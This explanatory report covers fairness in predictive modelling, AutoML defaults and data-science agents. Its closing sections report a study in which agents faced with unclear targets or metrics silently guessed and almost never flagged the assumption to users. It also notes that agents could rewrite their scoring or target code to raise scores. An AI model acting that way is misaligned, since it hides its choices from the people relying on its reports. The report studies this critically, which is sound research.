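In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) disputes the common view that such choices trade fairness against accuracy. He argues that accuracy always means accuracy for a chosen target, so a fairer model that looks less accurate may be better at predicting what matters. The medical spending example supports this. He also argues that measures such as equal error rates can't conflict with accuracy because they are about accuracy. That argument is weaker, because a tool can have equal error rates by being equally bad for everyone. In the example above, the court would equalise the false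 positive rates by mislabelling 100 more people.

### Models that score alike but disagree about people

Several models often score almost equally well but give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases, 25 in each of four types. The best possible linear models, which add up weighted features, get three types right and one wrong. There are four such models, and each gets a different type wrong, so the prediction for every case depends on which model is used. Any two of the models disagree about 50 cases. All four are exactly 75 per cent accurate, so measuring accuracy more precisely would not break the tie.

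Marx and colleagues looked for competing models in ProPublica's COMPAS data. One model that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from the best one. A team that simply picks the most accurate model decides all these cases by a difference in accuracy that may disappear on new data, probably without knowing that similarly accurate models give different predictions.

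The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. They can give different yes-or-no predictions for the same person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model is wrong 30 per cent of the time and another is wrong 31 per cent of the time, they can disagree about at most 61 per cent of people.

The 44 per cent figure is a worst case because it includes everyone on whom even one competing model disagrees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that the problem may be much milder than worst-case figures suggest. Reporting how often the models agree about each person is therefore more informative. If 99 per cent of them classify a defendant as low-risk,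 the choice of model hardly matters for that defendant, but if they split evenly, a judge should know that the label is close to arbitrary. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of high-risk systems look for comparably accurate models and tell the organisations using the systems about conflicting predictions.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

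Multiplicity may also let a team pick a fairer model with little loss of performance, and American law gives some firms a reason to look for one. A rejected applicant can bring a disparate impact claim by showing that a lender approves one group less often than another. If the lender replies that its model meets a legitimate business need, the applicant can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which meets that need equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Some legal scholars argue that lenders should therefore search for such models before anyone sues.

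Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that picking at random among roughly equally accurate models gives a much less fair result than looking for the fairest. But their definition of a model includes every possible way of labelling the people in the data, even some that no ordinary training could produce. Their results are therefore better evidence of what is possible in theory than of what a lender would find.

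A smaller gap in selection rates between groups on existing data does little to show that a model will work on new people. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who turned out well, plus everyone in a later set of applicants. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no gap on the second, but it is useless for anyone new. They therefore require a reasonable projection that an alternative model will be at least as accurate as the original on new people and have a significantly smaller gap.

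They tested a simple search on two public datasets: Adult, with its $50,000 income threshold, and German Credit, which labels people as good or bad credit risks. They trained models on random resamples of the data or with different seeds, picked the one with the smallest gap among 100 candidates, and checked it on data not used in the search. The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate. Utility is the true positive rate minus a penalty for false positives, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

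| Data and search | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree, resampling | −4.5* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression, resampling | −1.7* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6* | +0.013* | 30% |
| Adult, random forest, resampling | −1.0* | +0.012* | 37% |
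| German Credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 | −0.006 to +0.003 | 0.4% to 1.8% |

On Adult, the search reduced the gap on new data for every type of model, though by less than one percentage point for two of them, and logistic regression lost some utility. On German Credit it made no significant improvement, because the dataset is small and the gap was already tiny. The last column matters in court because a firm that searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer than the one it chose. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for that alone.

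A search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, provide a rule for stopping. The firm decides how much a reduction in the gap is worth and what it costs to train another model, and stops when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. It can't know the expected gain, but it can calculate an upper limit. After *t* models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

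1 − ((*t* − 1) / *δ* + 1)^(−1 / (*t* − 1)),

where *δ* is the accepted risk that this limit fails at any point in the search. With *δ* at 5 per cent, the limit is about 7.4 per cent after 100 models and 1 per cent after 1,000. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the next model can't reduce it by more than 10, so after 100 models the expected gain is at most 0.74 points. The true gain is usually much smaller.

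Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, training about 4 million models for roughly $165. The gap between White people and others often varied by about 20 per cent across models, but accuracy almost always varied by less than 5 per cent. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. But each search used only 3,000 records, and lenders may have millions. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining. A firm that has exhausted this search can still look for a fairer model by changing the features or the target.

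Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups, and the law is unclear on this. Hays and colleagues report that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept materially greater costs, but said in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives regulators a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory model exists, but the test counts only models that are at least as accurate for both groups.

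Some lenders are just as strict. Participants interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) described firms that allowed no drop in performance when they searched for an alternative model. One firm often did not test ordinary credit models, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would change. Marx and colleagues advise against ruling out a model over a small difference in training error, since the model with the slightly higher error may do better in use. A firm that allows no drop would reject a model that halved the gap between groups if its accuracy was a tenth of a percentage point lower, even if that difference was due to chance.

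## Which of these choices AutoML makes

AutoML searches for the best algorithm, but the user supplies the target and the records, and defaults usually set the features, the metric and the cut-off. A lender that accepts every default can have a working model within seconds, even though nobody has decided how much worse an unpaid loan is than a lost customer.

### How the search works

A lender gives an AutoML tool a table of 1,000 past loans and names the column that records whether each borrower repaid. A typical search then runs as follows:

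1. The tool divides the loans into five parts of 200.
2. It picks an algorithm and its settings, such as a decision tree with at most three questions per applicant.
3. It trains the tree on four parts and measures the error on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served once as the test.
4. It averages the five results. Say the tree misclassifies 7.0 per cent of loans.
5. It tries another candidate, perhaps a tree with up to ten questions, which misclassifies 7.8 per cent. Some tools pick candidates at random, while others use the earlier results to guess which settings are worth trying.
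6. When the time runs out, it keeps the candidate with the lowest average error.

Researchers call this the CASH problem, short for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the number of questions in the tree. In slightly simpler notation than Weerts and colleagues use, the tool looks for

(*A*_best, *λ*_best) = arg min (1/*k*) [*L*(*A*, *λ*, *T*₁, *V*₁) + … + *L*(*A*, *λ*, *T*ₖ, *V*ₖ)].

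*A* is an algorithm, *λ* its settings and *k* the number of parts. *T*₁ is the data used for training in the first round, and *V*₁ is the data used for testing. *L* is the loss, or the error according to the chosen metric, and "arg min" means the *A* and *λ* that make the average loss smallest.

The search varies only the algorithm *A* and its hyperparameters *λ*. The training data *T* and validation data *V*, which contain the target and the records, stay fixed, and so does the loss *L*, which the metric determines.

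Letting the search choose the target as well would not work, because error can rank models only when they predict the same thing for the same people. If 200 of the 1,000 borrowers missed a payment but the lender wrote off only 50 loans, a model that approves everybody is wrong 20 per cent of the time when the target is missed payments and 5 per cent of the time when it is write-offs. A search for the lowest error would therefore choose write-offs because they are rarer. If it could also choose the records, it would drop the people who are hardest to predict.

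The tool's developers also set the list of algorithms and settings to try. Weerts and colleagues point out that this list contains implicit decisions. For instance, some methods for correcting unfairness make partly random predictions, so a tool that includes them could give two identical applicants different answers.

### What happens when the user names only a target

AutoGluon is an open-source AutoML package from Amazon that trains a preset list of models and combines the best of them. Its tutorial shows a complete run of version 1.5, from December 2025, with default settings. The data describe 1,000 people from a US census file, and the task, as in the Adult dataset, is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The user only has to name the income column, and the software completes the rest of the run in 12 seconds.

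AutoGluon finds only two values in the column, so it treats the task as a yes-or-no prediction. It then uses the higher income as the positive value, which is described in the log as "arbitrarily selected". According to its reference documentation, AutoGluon sorts the two values and takes the second.

Sorting the labels alphabetically to choose the positive class doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect metrics such as F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases found). For example, if 100 of 1,000 loans went unpaid and a model flagged 100 loans as likely to go unpaid, 50 of them correctly, its F1 score is 0.50 with "unpaid" as the positive class and 0.94 with "repaid". A lender that labels its loans "repaid" and "unpaid" therefore gets 0.50, while one that labels them "failed" and "repaid" gets 0.94, because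 the label that comes second alphabetically is treated as positive.

When a target has more than two categories, AutoGluon by default excludes from training any category with fewer than ten records. If a hospital trained a model to predict diagnoses and its table had only nine patients with a rare disease, the model would never predict that disease.

The run in the tutorial used all 14 columns as features, including race, sex and native country. AutoGluon estimated that removing race would lower accuracy by 0.07 percentage points and removing sex by 0.04, too little to distinguish from zero. Keeping these sensitive attributes therefore gained almost nothing. If only the sex column were removed, another column would still reveal sex by listing people as "husband" or "wife". The user can exclude any column, but has to think to do so. The final evaluation gives seven scores for the whole test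 set and none for separate groups.

Another of the 14 columns was *fnlwgt*, the survey's estimate of how many people each record represents. Somebody familiar with the survey would more likely use this column to weight the records, and AutoGluon has an option for that. But nobody could tell from the numbers alone that they are weights, and here AutoGluon treated them as a fact about each person, like age. This did little harm because the column contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

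The software used accuracy as its metric and 0.5 as its cut-off. The model classified 85 per cent of 9,769 new people correctly. The published scores imply that it missed about 1,000 of the roughly 2,320 people who earned more than $50,000 and wrongly flagged about 460 others. Whether that balance of errors is good depends on what the prediction is for, which the user never had to specify.

AutoGluon chose the final model by testing the candidates on 200 people it had held out. It picked a weighted combination of four models, which predicted correctly for 175 of them, over the best single model, which predicted correctly for 172. The test was so small that the choice depended on a difference of three people. On the 9,769 new people, the single model did slightly better than the combination, with 16 more correct predictions.

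AutoGluon logs most of these choices, along with instructions for changing them. Its tutorial recommends the default quality setting only for prototypes and tells users to specify the metric if they know which one matters. The choices are therefore visible, at least to a user who reads the log and understands why "evaluation metric: 'accuracy'" might be a problem.

How the tool chooses which records to hold out is easier to overlook. According to AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.fit* (version 1.6), it picks them at random unless the user describes how the data are organised. If one borrower has five loans, a random split may put three in training and two in the test, and the model can then score well by memorising that borrower. If lending conditions have changed, a random split mixes old and new loans, although the lender will use the model only on future ones. The user can tell the software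 to keep each borrower's loans together or to hold out the most recent period, but can't combine these two options.

### Defaults that differ between products

Amazon also offers AutoGluon through SageMaker AI, its paid machine-learning service. According to Amazon Web Services' *AutoGluon-Tabular hyperparameters*, that version uses AUC for yes-or-no targets, whereas AutoGluon itself uses accuracy. Red Hat's *AutoML evaluation metrics* lists accuracy as the default for Red Hat's product.

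The difference can change which model a lender gets. In the earlier example of three models tested on 1,000 loans, a tool that ranks by accuracy would pick model A, and one that ranks by AUC would pick B or C. A team that moves a project from a laptop to SageMaker and doesn't set the metric changes its definition of a good model, probably without noticing.

The choice of metric can also change the cut-off. For metrics calculated from yes-or-no predictions, such as F1, AutoGluon can look for the cut-off that gives the best score. It skipped this step in the tutorial because 200 held-out people were too few, and according to the log, changing the cut-off seldom improves accuracy. AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.calibrate_decision_threshold* warns that a cut-off tuned for one metric can worsen results on others. AUC does not use a cut-off, so the setting stays at 0.5 for a team that chooses AUC.

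None of these procedures accounts for the cost of an error unless the user builds it into the metric. A lender that loses five times as much on an unpaid loan as on a lost customer should refuse applicants whose risk of not repaying is above 17 per cent, but with the default cut-off it would approve those with a risk of up to 50 per cent.

### Automatic checks on features

Two commercial products, DataRobot and H2O Driverless AI, check the features before training a model. DataRobot's *Feature lists* describes a default list called "Informative Features", which leaves out duplicate columns, reference numbers, columns with the same value in every row and other columns that seem uninformative. If the software detects possible leakage, it switches to a second list that also leaves out the columns involved. Users can see what was removed and build their own list.

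These rules work well for columns that are useless for any purpose. But they depend on patterns in the table, and a column can look uninformative because of how an organisation collected it. DataRobot lists a high share of missing values as one reason to leave out a column. A hospital that had measured the second kidney marker, cystatin C, in only a few patients might therefore lose the column that could have made race unnecessary. Race would stay on the list because it has few missing values and helps predict many outcomes.

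Driverless AI tests for leakage more explicitly. According to *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, part of H2O's documentation for version 1.10, the software first finds the features that matter most for predicting the target, then trains a simple model on each one alone. If one of these models reaches an AUC of 0.8, the software notifies the user, and if the AUC exceeds 0.999, it drops the feature.

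The earlier example of calls from debt collectors shows what these thresholds mean in practice. The collectors had called 48 of the 50 borrowers who did not repay and 20 of the 950 who did. For a feature with only two values, the AUC is the average of the share of positive cases it flags and the share of negative cases it leaves alone:

AUC = ½ × (48/50 + 930/950) ≈ 0.97.

Driverless AI would notify the lender about this feature but keep it in the model. Someone would still have to read the notification and recognise the leak.

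The thresholds can also miss leakage or flag legitimate features. An income column that staff update whenever a borrower asks for more time might have an AUC of 0.65 and go unflagged. A good blood test might reach 0.85 for the disease it detects, and the software would flag it even though the doctor has the result on the day of the decision. Lowering the threshold for dropping features would remove more leaks but also more good tests. No threshold can separate the two, because the software measures how closely a feature is associated with the target, not when somebody recorded it.

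### What the user, the defaults and the search each decide

The table applies to a user who, as in the AutoGluon tutorial, supplies tabular data, names the target and accepts the defaults for everything else.

| Choice | Made by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | User | Someone settles it before the tool starts |
| Actions | User | The tool returns predictions, whatever the decision-maker can do with them |
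| Construct | User | The tool works only with recorded columns |
| Target and proxy | User | The tool will not start without the name of a column |
| Type of target and positive class | Default | The tool infers them from the values in the column |
| Source of the data | User | The tool accepts the table as it is |
| Exclusion criteria | User, with one default | The tool keeps the rows it receives, except those in very rare categories |
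| Missing values | Default | The tool handles them and advises users not to fill them in first |
| Features | Default | AutoGluon used every column in the tutorial; DataRobot and Driverless AI may drop some |
| Sensitive attributes | Default | The tool treats them as ordinary features and compares no groups |
| Records held out for testing | Default | The tool picks them at random |
| Metric | Default | Accuracy or AUC, depending on the product |
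| Algorithm and settings | Search | The tool tries candidates from its developers' list |
| Final model | Search | The highest score on the held-out records wins |
| Cut-off | Default, or search for some metrics | 0.5, or the value that gives the best score |

The search makes two choices that used to take up much of data scientists' time. Both are mostly technical, except for choosing among models with similar scores. Nearly all the value judgments are in the other rows. When a choice is left to the user, it is at least clear that someone made it. The defaults need more attention, because a user can finish a project without learning that there was a choice to make.

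### What researchers thought software could not automate

In 2020, the steps before the search still seemed to be work for people. *A Level-wise Taxonomic Perspective on Automated Machine Learning to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker Santu, Hassan et al., 2020) sorted tools into seven levels of autonomy by which tasks they performed.

| Level | What the software does | Examples in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to machine learning; people program the algorithms | Python, Java |
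| 1 | Runs a basic learning algorithm | A simple decision tree program |
| 2 | Offers separate tools for training and comparing models | scikit-learn |
| 3 | Trains and compares models together | DataRobot, H2O |
| 4 | Also builds features from the raw data | RapidMiner |
| 5 | Also builds the labels and training examples for a given task | ComposeML |
| 6 | Also formulates the task, summarises the results and makes recommendations | None |

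They said the top level is empty because formulating a task takes repeated conversations between a data scientist and someone who knows the field, and the result has no objective score. An app company, for example, may want to predict whether people enjoy its product but settle for predicting the number of sessions per week, which is easier to define and may be less relevant. Practitioners they cite think the right prediction goal is often more important than the choice of algorithm. That fits the nursing programme, where changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected.

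Kalyan Veeramachaneni, one of the researchers behind the taxonomy, still held this view a year later. He told Zewe (2021), in *3 Questions*, that problem formulation was "refusing to be automated". But he thought software could help by listing prediction tasks that the data would support, so that an expert could pick one.

Such a list would have been useful to the hospital because it might have shown total cost, emergency visits and chronic conditions side by side. But software that builds prediction tasks from recorded columns cannot build one for illness that no doctor recorded, and the expert who picks from the list may not think of it either.

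Both sources are now out of date. AutoGluon 1.4 came with MLZero, a data-science agent that, according to AutoGluon's *What's New*, takes the package "from 3 lines of code to 0". Users used to name the target in one of those three lines. Agents now attempt the tasks at level 6, so the empty row in the table no longer shows what software leaves to people.

### Whether automating more would make models fairer

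Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated but that AutoML can help people who work on it. Their main reason is that some of the necessary information, such as whether biased policing has affected arrest records, is not in the dataset. A tool could detect that arrest rates differ between groups and prompt the user to explain why, but it could not determine the reason itself.

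They also point out that a model can satisfy a fairness metric while defeating its purpose. For example, an employer could invite equal shares of men and women to interviews but choose the least qualified women, few of whom would then get the job. Even a flawless metric would not determine which project to pursue. A city can use the same benefit records to look for fraud or to find eligible people who have not applied, and no search over models compares those two goals.

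What AutoML does well is to show the options once people have settled the target and the metrics. Imagine that it finds four models with these results:

| Model | Error rate | Gap between groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 15% | 12 |
| Q | 16% | 6 |
| R | 17% | 7 |
| S | 20% | 2 |

Nobody needs to consider R, because Q is better on both measures. The other three form the Pareto front, meaning that switching from one to another improves one measure but worsens the other. A tool set in advance to keep the gap below 5 points would return only S, and the lender would not learn that accepting a gap of 6 points would cut the error rate from 20 to 16 per cent. Weerts and colleagues therefore see advantages in showing the whole front, particularly while people are still working out what they want. The lender must still make a value judgment to choose between P, Q and S, but can compare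 their error rates and gaps when doing so.

Weerts and colleagues cite studies in which tuning ordinary algorithms worked at least as well as using algorithms designed for fairness. The evidence is limited. Of the nine papers on fairness-aware AutoML whose datasets they list, seven used Adult, six used COMPAS, and none used more than four datasets. Adult's results depend heavily on its $50,000 threshold, and ProPublica's COMPAS file contains a sampling error. Weerts and colleagues refuse to endorse using such benchmarks to claim progress in fairness.

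A better argument for automation is that people do many of these steps badly. The team at CarCorp changed its target several times for convenience, and more than half of the papers at two machine-learning conferences used accuracy as a metric. A documented default is the same for everyone, and an outsider can look it up. Software can also prevent technical mistakes, such as testing a model on records used to train it. And because a run can take only seconds, a hospital could train models to predict cost, avoidable cost and illness in the time it takes to discuss one of them, although someone still has to think of trying all three.

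In *Position*, Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) accept much of this case but object to tools that people start once and then leave alone. Users often discover what they want only when they see the first results. A bank that asks for the best score may get a very complex model that barely beats one its staff could explain. Only then may it realise that explanations mattered. Lindauer and colleagues think automation can reduce some human bias, but people still choose the data and the goals, and a more automated process is harder for a reviewer to check. They want software to handle repetitive work such as tuning settings, with people involved throughout.

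The main worry about relying on such tools is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, even when other information contradicts it. Lindauer and colleagues cite a study in which users who knew little about machine learning overestimated how well they understood a model produced by AutoML. Weerts and colleagues cite another in which practitioners took the output of model-explanation tools at face value. The second study was not about AutoML, but it suggests that adding explanations to a tool won't necessarily make people more careful.

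Other evidence suggests that some users are more cautious. In a study that Lindauer and colleagues also cite, participants built their models by hand when the stakes were high, because they found AutoML too hard to interpret. Users with more technical expertise tend to prefer less automation. Over-trust may therefore be mostly a problem among beginners, who are also the people AutoML is supposed to attract. These findings concern trust and understanding in general and don't show how often someone accepts a bad metric or target, so the size of that problem is unknown.

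Weerts and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, so that the software makes users stop and think at certain points. AutoGluon already does this for the target, which the user must name before it will run. Requiring a metric as well would add a few words of code. Some people would type "accuracy" without thinking, but at least the choice would be in their code, where a colleague could ask about it.

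## Which of these choices data-science agents make

AutoGluon requires the user to name the column to predict. A data-science agent needs only an instruction such as "predict which customers will leave", and if no column records who left, the agent has to create one.

Suppose an online shop wants to predict which of its 1,000 customers will leave. Sixty have closed their accounts, 150 have bought nothing for six months, and 400 have bought nothing for a month. Any of these groups could count as customers who have left. A model trained on closed accounts finds people who take the trouble to close their accounts, while one trained on a month without purchases mostly finds people who shop rarely. AutoML requires someone at the shop to choose a definition before training starts, whereas an agent can choose one in a line of code without anyone at the shop having thought about it.

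### How an agent builds a model

An agent combines a language model with software that lets it open files, run code and read the results. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, describe agents that imitate the way a data scientist builds and improves a pipeline. A typical run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the instruction and looks at the files, including the column names, some of the records and the number of missing values.
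2. It writes a plan.
3. It writes code that cleans the data, defines the target, selects features and trains a model.
4. It runs the code. If the code fails, it reads the error message and tries to fix the problem.
5. It scores the model on held-out records.
6. It changes something and repeats steps 3 to 5, keeping the version with the best score, until it runs out of time or attempts.
7. It returns a script and its predictions, often with a written summary.

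This resembles an AutoML search, but AutoML varies only the algorithm and its settings, while an agent can rewrite any line of its script, including the lines that delete records, define the target or calculate the score. A better score may therefore come from an easier task instead of a better model. Competitions and benchmarks prevent this by scoring every entry the same way, but a workplace project may have no outside scorer.

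*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 agents and found that most concentrated on exploring data and building models and neglected "business understanding", the stage at which people work out what the model is for. More than 90 per cent had no explicit mechanisms for trust and safety.

### What commercial agents take over

Large software companies now sell such agents. In April 2026 Google announced that its Data Science Agent was generally available. *What's new in the Agentic Data Cloud* (Gutmans and Ahmad, 2026) describes it as automating the work "from wrangling to training". Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, launched a competing agent, Genie Code, in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks launches data engineering copilot and acquires agent evaluation startup Quotient AI* (2026).

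In Google Cloud's tutorial *Use natural language to analyze data with the Data Science Agent*, neither the user's instruction nor the agent's plan specifies which measure of sales to predict, or over what period. The user asks for a model that predicts liquor sales by store, using public data from Iowa. The agent plans to prepare the data by "selecting relevant features" and to evaluate the model with "standard regression metrics". The data include both the volume sold and the sales in dollars, and a shop that sells a lot of cheap vodka may rank high by volume but low by dollars.

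The user can still find out what Google's agent chose, because it shows its code and reasoning at each step and waits for the user to click "Accept and run". But its plan doesn't name the features or the metric, so a user who wants to check them has to read the code.

Some suggested prompts leave even more to the agent. Google Cloud's *Use the Colab Enterprise Data Science Agent with BigQuery* includes one that asks for a classification model on a census income table without specifying the target, metric, features or records to use. The table's name makes income the obvious target. Another prompt asks the agent to work out whether missing values need to be "replaced or removed", and removing them is an exclusion criterion.

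Databricks' agent can also look for the data. In one sample prompt in *Use Genie Code for data science*, a user asks which table contains a bakery's transactions. In another, a user asks for a model that predicts "churn", the loss of customers, and for its accuracy and AUC. The user doesn't say which metric should decide between models, and accuracy and AUC can favour different ones, as they did for the lender with 1,000 past loans. According to the manual, the agent may ask clarifying questions about complex tasks and may ask for approval before running code, but users can switch on automatic approval.

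Hanlin Tang, a chief technology officer at Databricks, told SiliconANGLE that he used to write code for the "grungy work" of finding and filling in missing values, and that Genie Code had automated much of it. But Guha and colleagues found that this work can widen the gaps between groups.

Powell, Oshri and Hutchins (2026) write in *What's new in Genie Code at Data + AI Summit 2026* that a generic coding agent has not seen how a team weighs one objective against another, "so it guesses". Their solution is for Genie Code to learn from the team's earlier work how the team builds features and evaluates models. That should produce fewer arbitrary choices, but it also repeats the team's old choices. If a hospital has always predicted spending, an agent that follows its habits will probably predict spending too.

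Powell and colleagues also list correcting for "class imbalance", where one outcome is much rarer than the other, among the details the agent handles. A common correction gives the rare outcome more weight in training. Suppose 5 per cent of loans go unpaid and the agent weights them to count as much as all the repaid loans together. That multiplies the odds of non-payment by 19, so an applicant with a true risk of 5 per cent gets a predicted risk of 50 per cent. If the lender then applies its cut-off of 17 per cent without recalibrating the model, it will refuse everyone with a true risk above about 1 per cent, so a seemingly technical correction will have overridden its judgment about the cost of errors.

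Databricks says that 90 per cent of its customers use its Genie products. That figure covers several products, so it doesn't show how many customers let an agent build models. Powell and colleagues quote a consultant at Bosch who runs at least 15 Genie Code sessions in parallel every day, and a customer at Danfoss who got from raw data to a model ready for use in 90 minutes. Databricks chose these examples, but at that pace few users are likely to read every line of code before they approve it.

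The table compares what AutoML does with what an agent can do when the instruction leaves a choice open. The user still supplies the goal and the possible actions.

| Choice | With AutoML | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The user supplies a table | The agent may search for one |
| Target | The user names a column | The agent may pick a column or create one |
| Exclusion criteria | The tool keeps nearly all the rows | The agent's code may delete records |
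| Missing values | The tool applies a default | The agent picks a method |
| Features | The tool uses every column, or those that pass automatic checks | The agent selects columns by name and description, and may build new ones |
| Sensitive attributes | The tool treats them as ordinary features | The agent may use them, drop them or compare groups |
| Metric | The tool applies a default | The agent picks one |
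| Cut-off | The tool uses 0.5 or searches for the best score | The agent sets one or accepts a library's default |
| Record of the choices | The tool writes a log | The agent leaves code and writes a summary |

### When the instruction doesn't identify the target

Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested what agents do when an instruction leaves out the target or the metric. They started with tasks modelled on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions that specify exactly what entrants must predict and how they will be scored. They made the target unclear in 51 tasks and the metric unclear in another 61. Language models and human reviewers checked that each edited task had at least two reasonable interpretations and that the choice between them mattered.

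Agents built on five models attempted each task under three conditions. In the first, they got the original, complete instruction. In the second, they got the unclear version and could not ask about it, although they could mention the problem in their answer. In the third, they got the unclear version and could ask one question before modelling. Another language model, which knew the intended target or metric, answered truthfully but revealed only what the agent had asked about.

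One task was to predict how many bicycles people would hire each hour. The researchers renamed the target column "val_1" and added an invented column, "val_2". They also gave the features meaningless names and replaced "predicted count" in the instruction with "predicted value". In other tasks the true target was val_2.

To make the false target plausible, the researchers took features only weakly related to the true target and combined them into a score for each record. They then gave the lowest true value to the record with the lowest score, the next lowest value to the next record, and so on, so the two columns contained the same values in a different order. Finally, they added noise to make the false target about as easy to predict as the true one, though a noticeable difference in difficulty remained in seven of the 51 tasks. None of six automatic methods for guessing the true column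 did significantly better than chance.

The table gives the results. A score of 1 is the best known result, and 0 is no better than a simple baseline.

| Model | Wrong target, no question allowed | Wrong target, one question allowed | Average score: complete / unclear / unclear with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 / 0.44 / 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 / 0.39 / 0.45 |
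| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 / 0.32 / 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 / 0.32 / 0.52 |

The error rates of 39 to 63 per cent are weak evidence of how good the models are. The researchers designed the two columns to be indistinguishable, so a coin toss would pick the wrong one half the time. Always picking val_1 would be wrong in 20 of the 51 tasks, or 39 per cent, the same as the best model. The important question is whether the agents told anyone they were guessing.

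At most 4 per cent of any model's final answers presented the target as an assumption that the user could correct, yet some agents had noticed the problem. Gemini 3 Flash stated it outright in its reasoning or code in 64 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 30 per cent. The other two models hardly ever stated it, though they sometimes hinted at it.

Stoisser and colleagues call these failures silent, which is slightly too strong. Depending on the model, between 12 and 75 per cent of final answers named the chosen target, though without inviting the user to correct it. In those cases, a careful reader who knew the project's purpose could have caught the mistake. The instruction also ended with a requirement to run the code and produce the file, which may have discouraged the agent from raising doubts.

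The original data in the bicycle task had columns for casual and registered customers, which added up to the total. Gemini 3 Flash assumed that val_1 and val_2 were those columns and predicted their sum. It scored 0.69, compared with 0.94 when it had the complete instruction. When it could ask, it learned the true target and scored 0.94 again.

### When the instruction doesn't name the metric

For the 61 other tasks, the researchers kept the data and the target and removed only the metric. One task was to detect cacti in aerial photographs. The original instruction specified AUC as the metric, while the edited version mentioned only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". An agent therefore had to decide whether to submit probabilities, which suit AUC, or yes-or-no answers, which suit accuracy.

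Between 5 and 18 per cent of runs produced a serious model for the wrong metric. In a task to predict which requests for a pizza would succeed, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones, although the metric was AUC. It scored 0.34, compared with 0.59 when it was given the metric. Its model may have contained useful information about which requests were more likely to succeed, but most of that information was lost because it submitted only yes-or-no answers.

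In another 8 to 49 per cent of runs, the agent made no real attempt and submitted something like the same prediction for every record. Stoisser and colleagues count these as silent failures too, which brings the total to between 16 and 62 per cent. But when agents could ask about the metric, the share of runs with no real attempt fell substantially only for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 21 to 5 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it stayed at 33 per cent. So the missing metric can't explain most of these failures, and 5 to 18 per cent is the better estimate of how often an agent pursued the wrong metric.

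Agents rarely noticed that the metric was missing. Each model mentioned the gap in its reasoning or code in at most 9 per cent of runs, and no final answer invited the user to correct the agent's choice of metric. This may be because agents are trained on the work of people, who often overlook the metric too.

### Whether agents know when to ask

Agents that could ask one question recovered roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the score they had lost to an unclear target, and most or all of what they had lost to an unclear metric. An office could not expect to recover as much, because the model answering the questions was always available and always right, while a real manager may not know the answer or may not have decided yet.

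Letting agents ask questions helps only if they ask when the task is unclear. When simply allowed one question, agents asked one in roughly 79 to 100 per cent of unclear tasks, but also in roughly 33 to 100 per cent of complete ones. Many of the unnecessary questions were about style or were requests for modelling advice. The researchers then told agents to ask only if they could not work out the task from the instruction and data, and warned them of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The table shows how often agents asked under these stricter rules.

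| Model | Unclear target | Complete instruction, same tasks | Unclear metric | Complete instruction, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 51% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the models almost always asked when the target was unclear. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro often asked about a missing metric, and it still failed to ask in 30 per cent of cases. A user who relies on the agent to ask about missing choices will therefore be asked about the target more often than the metric.

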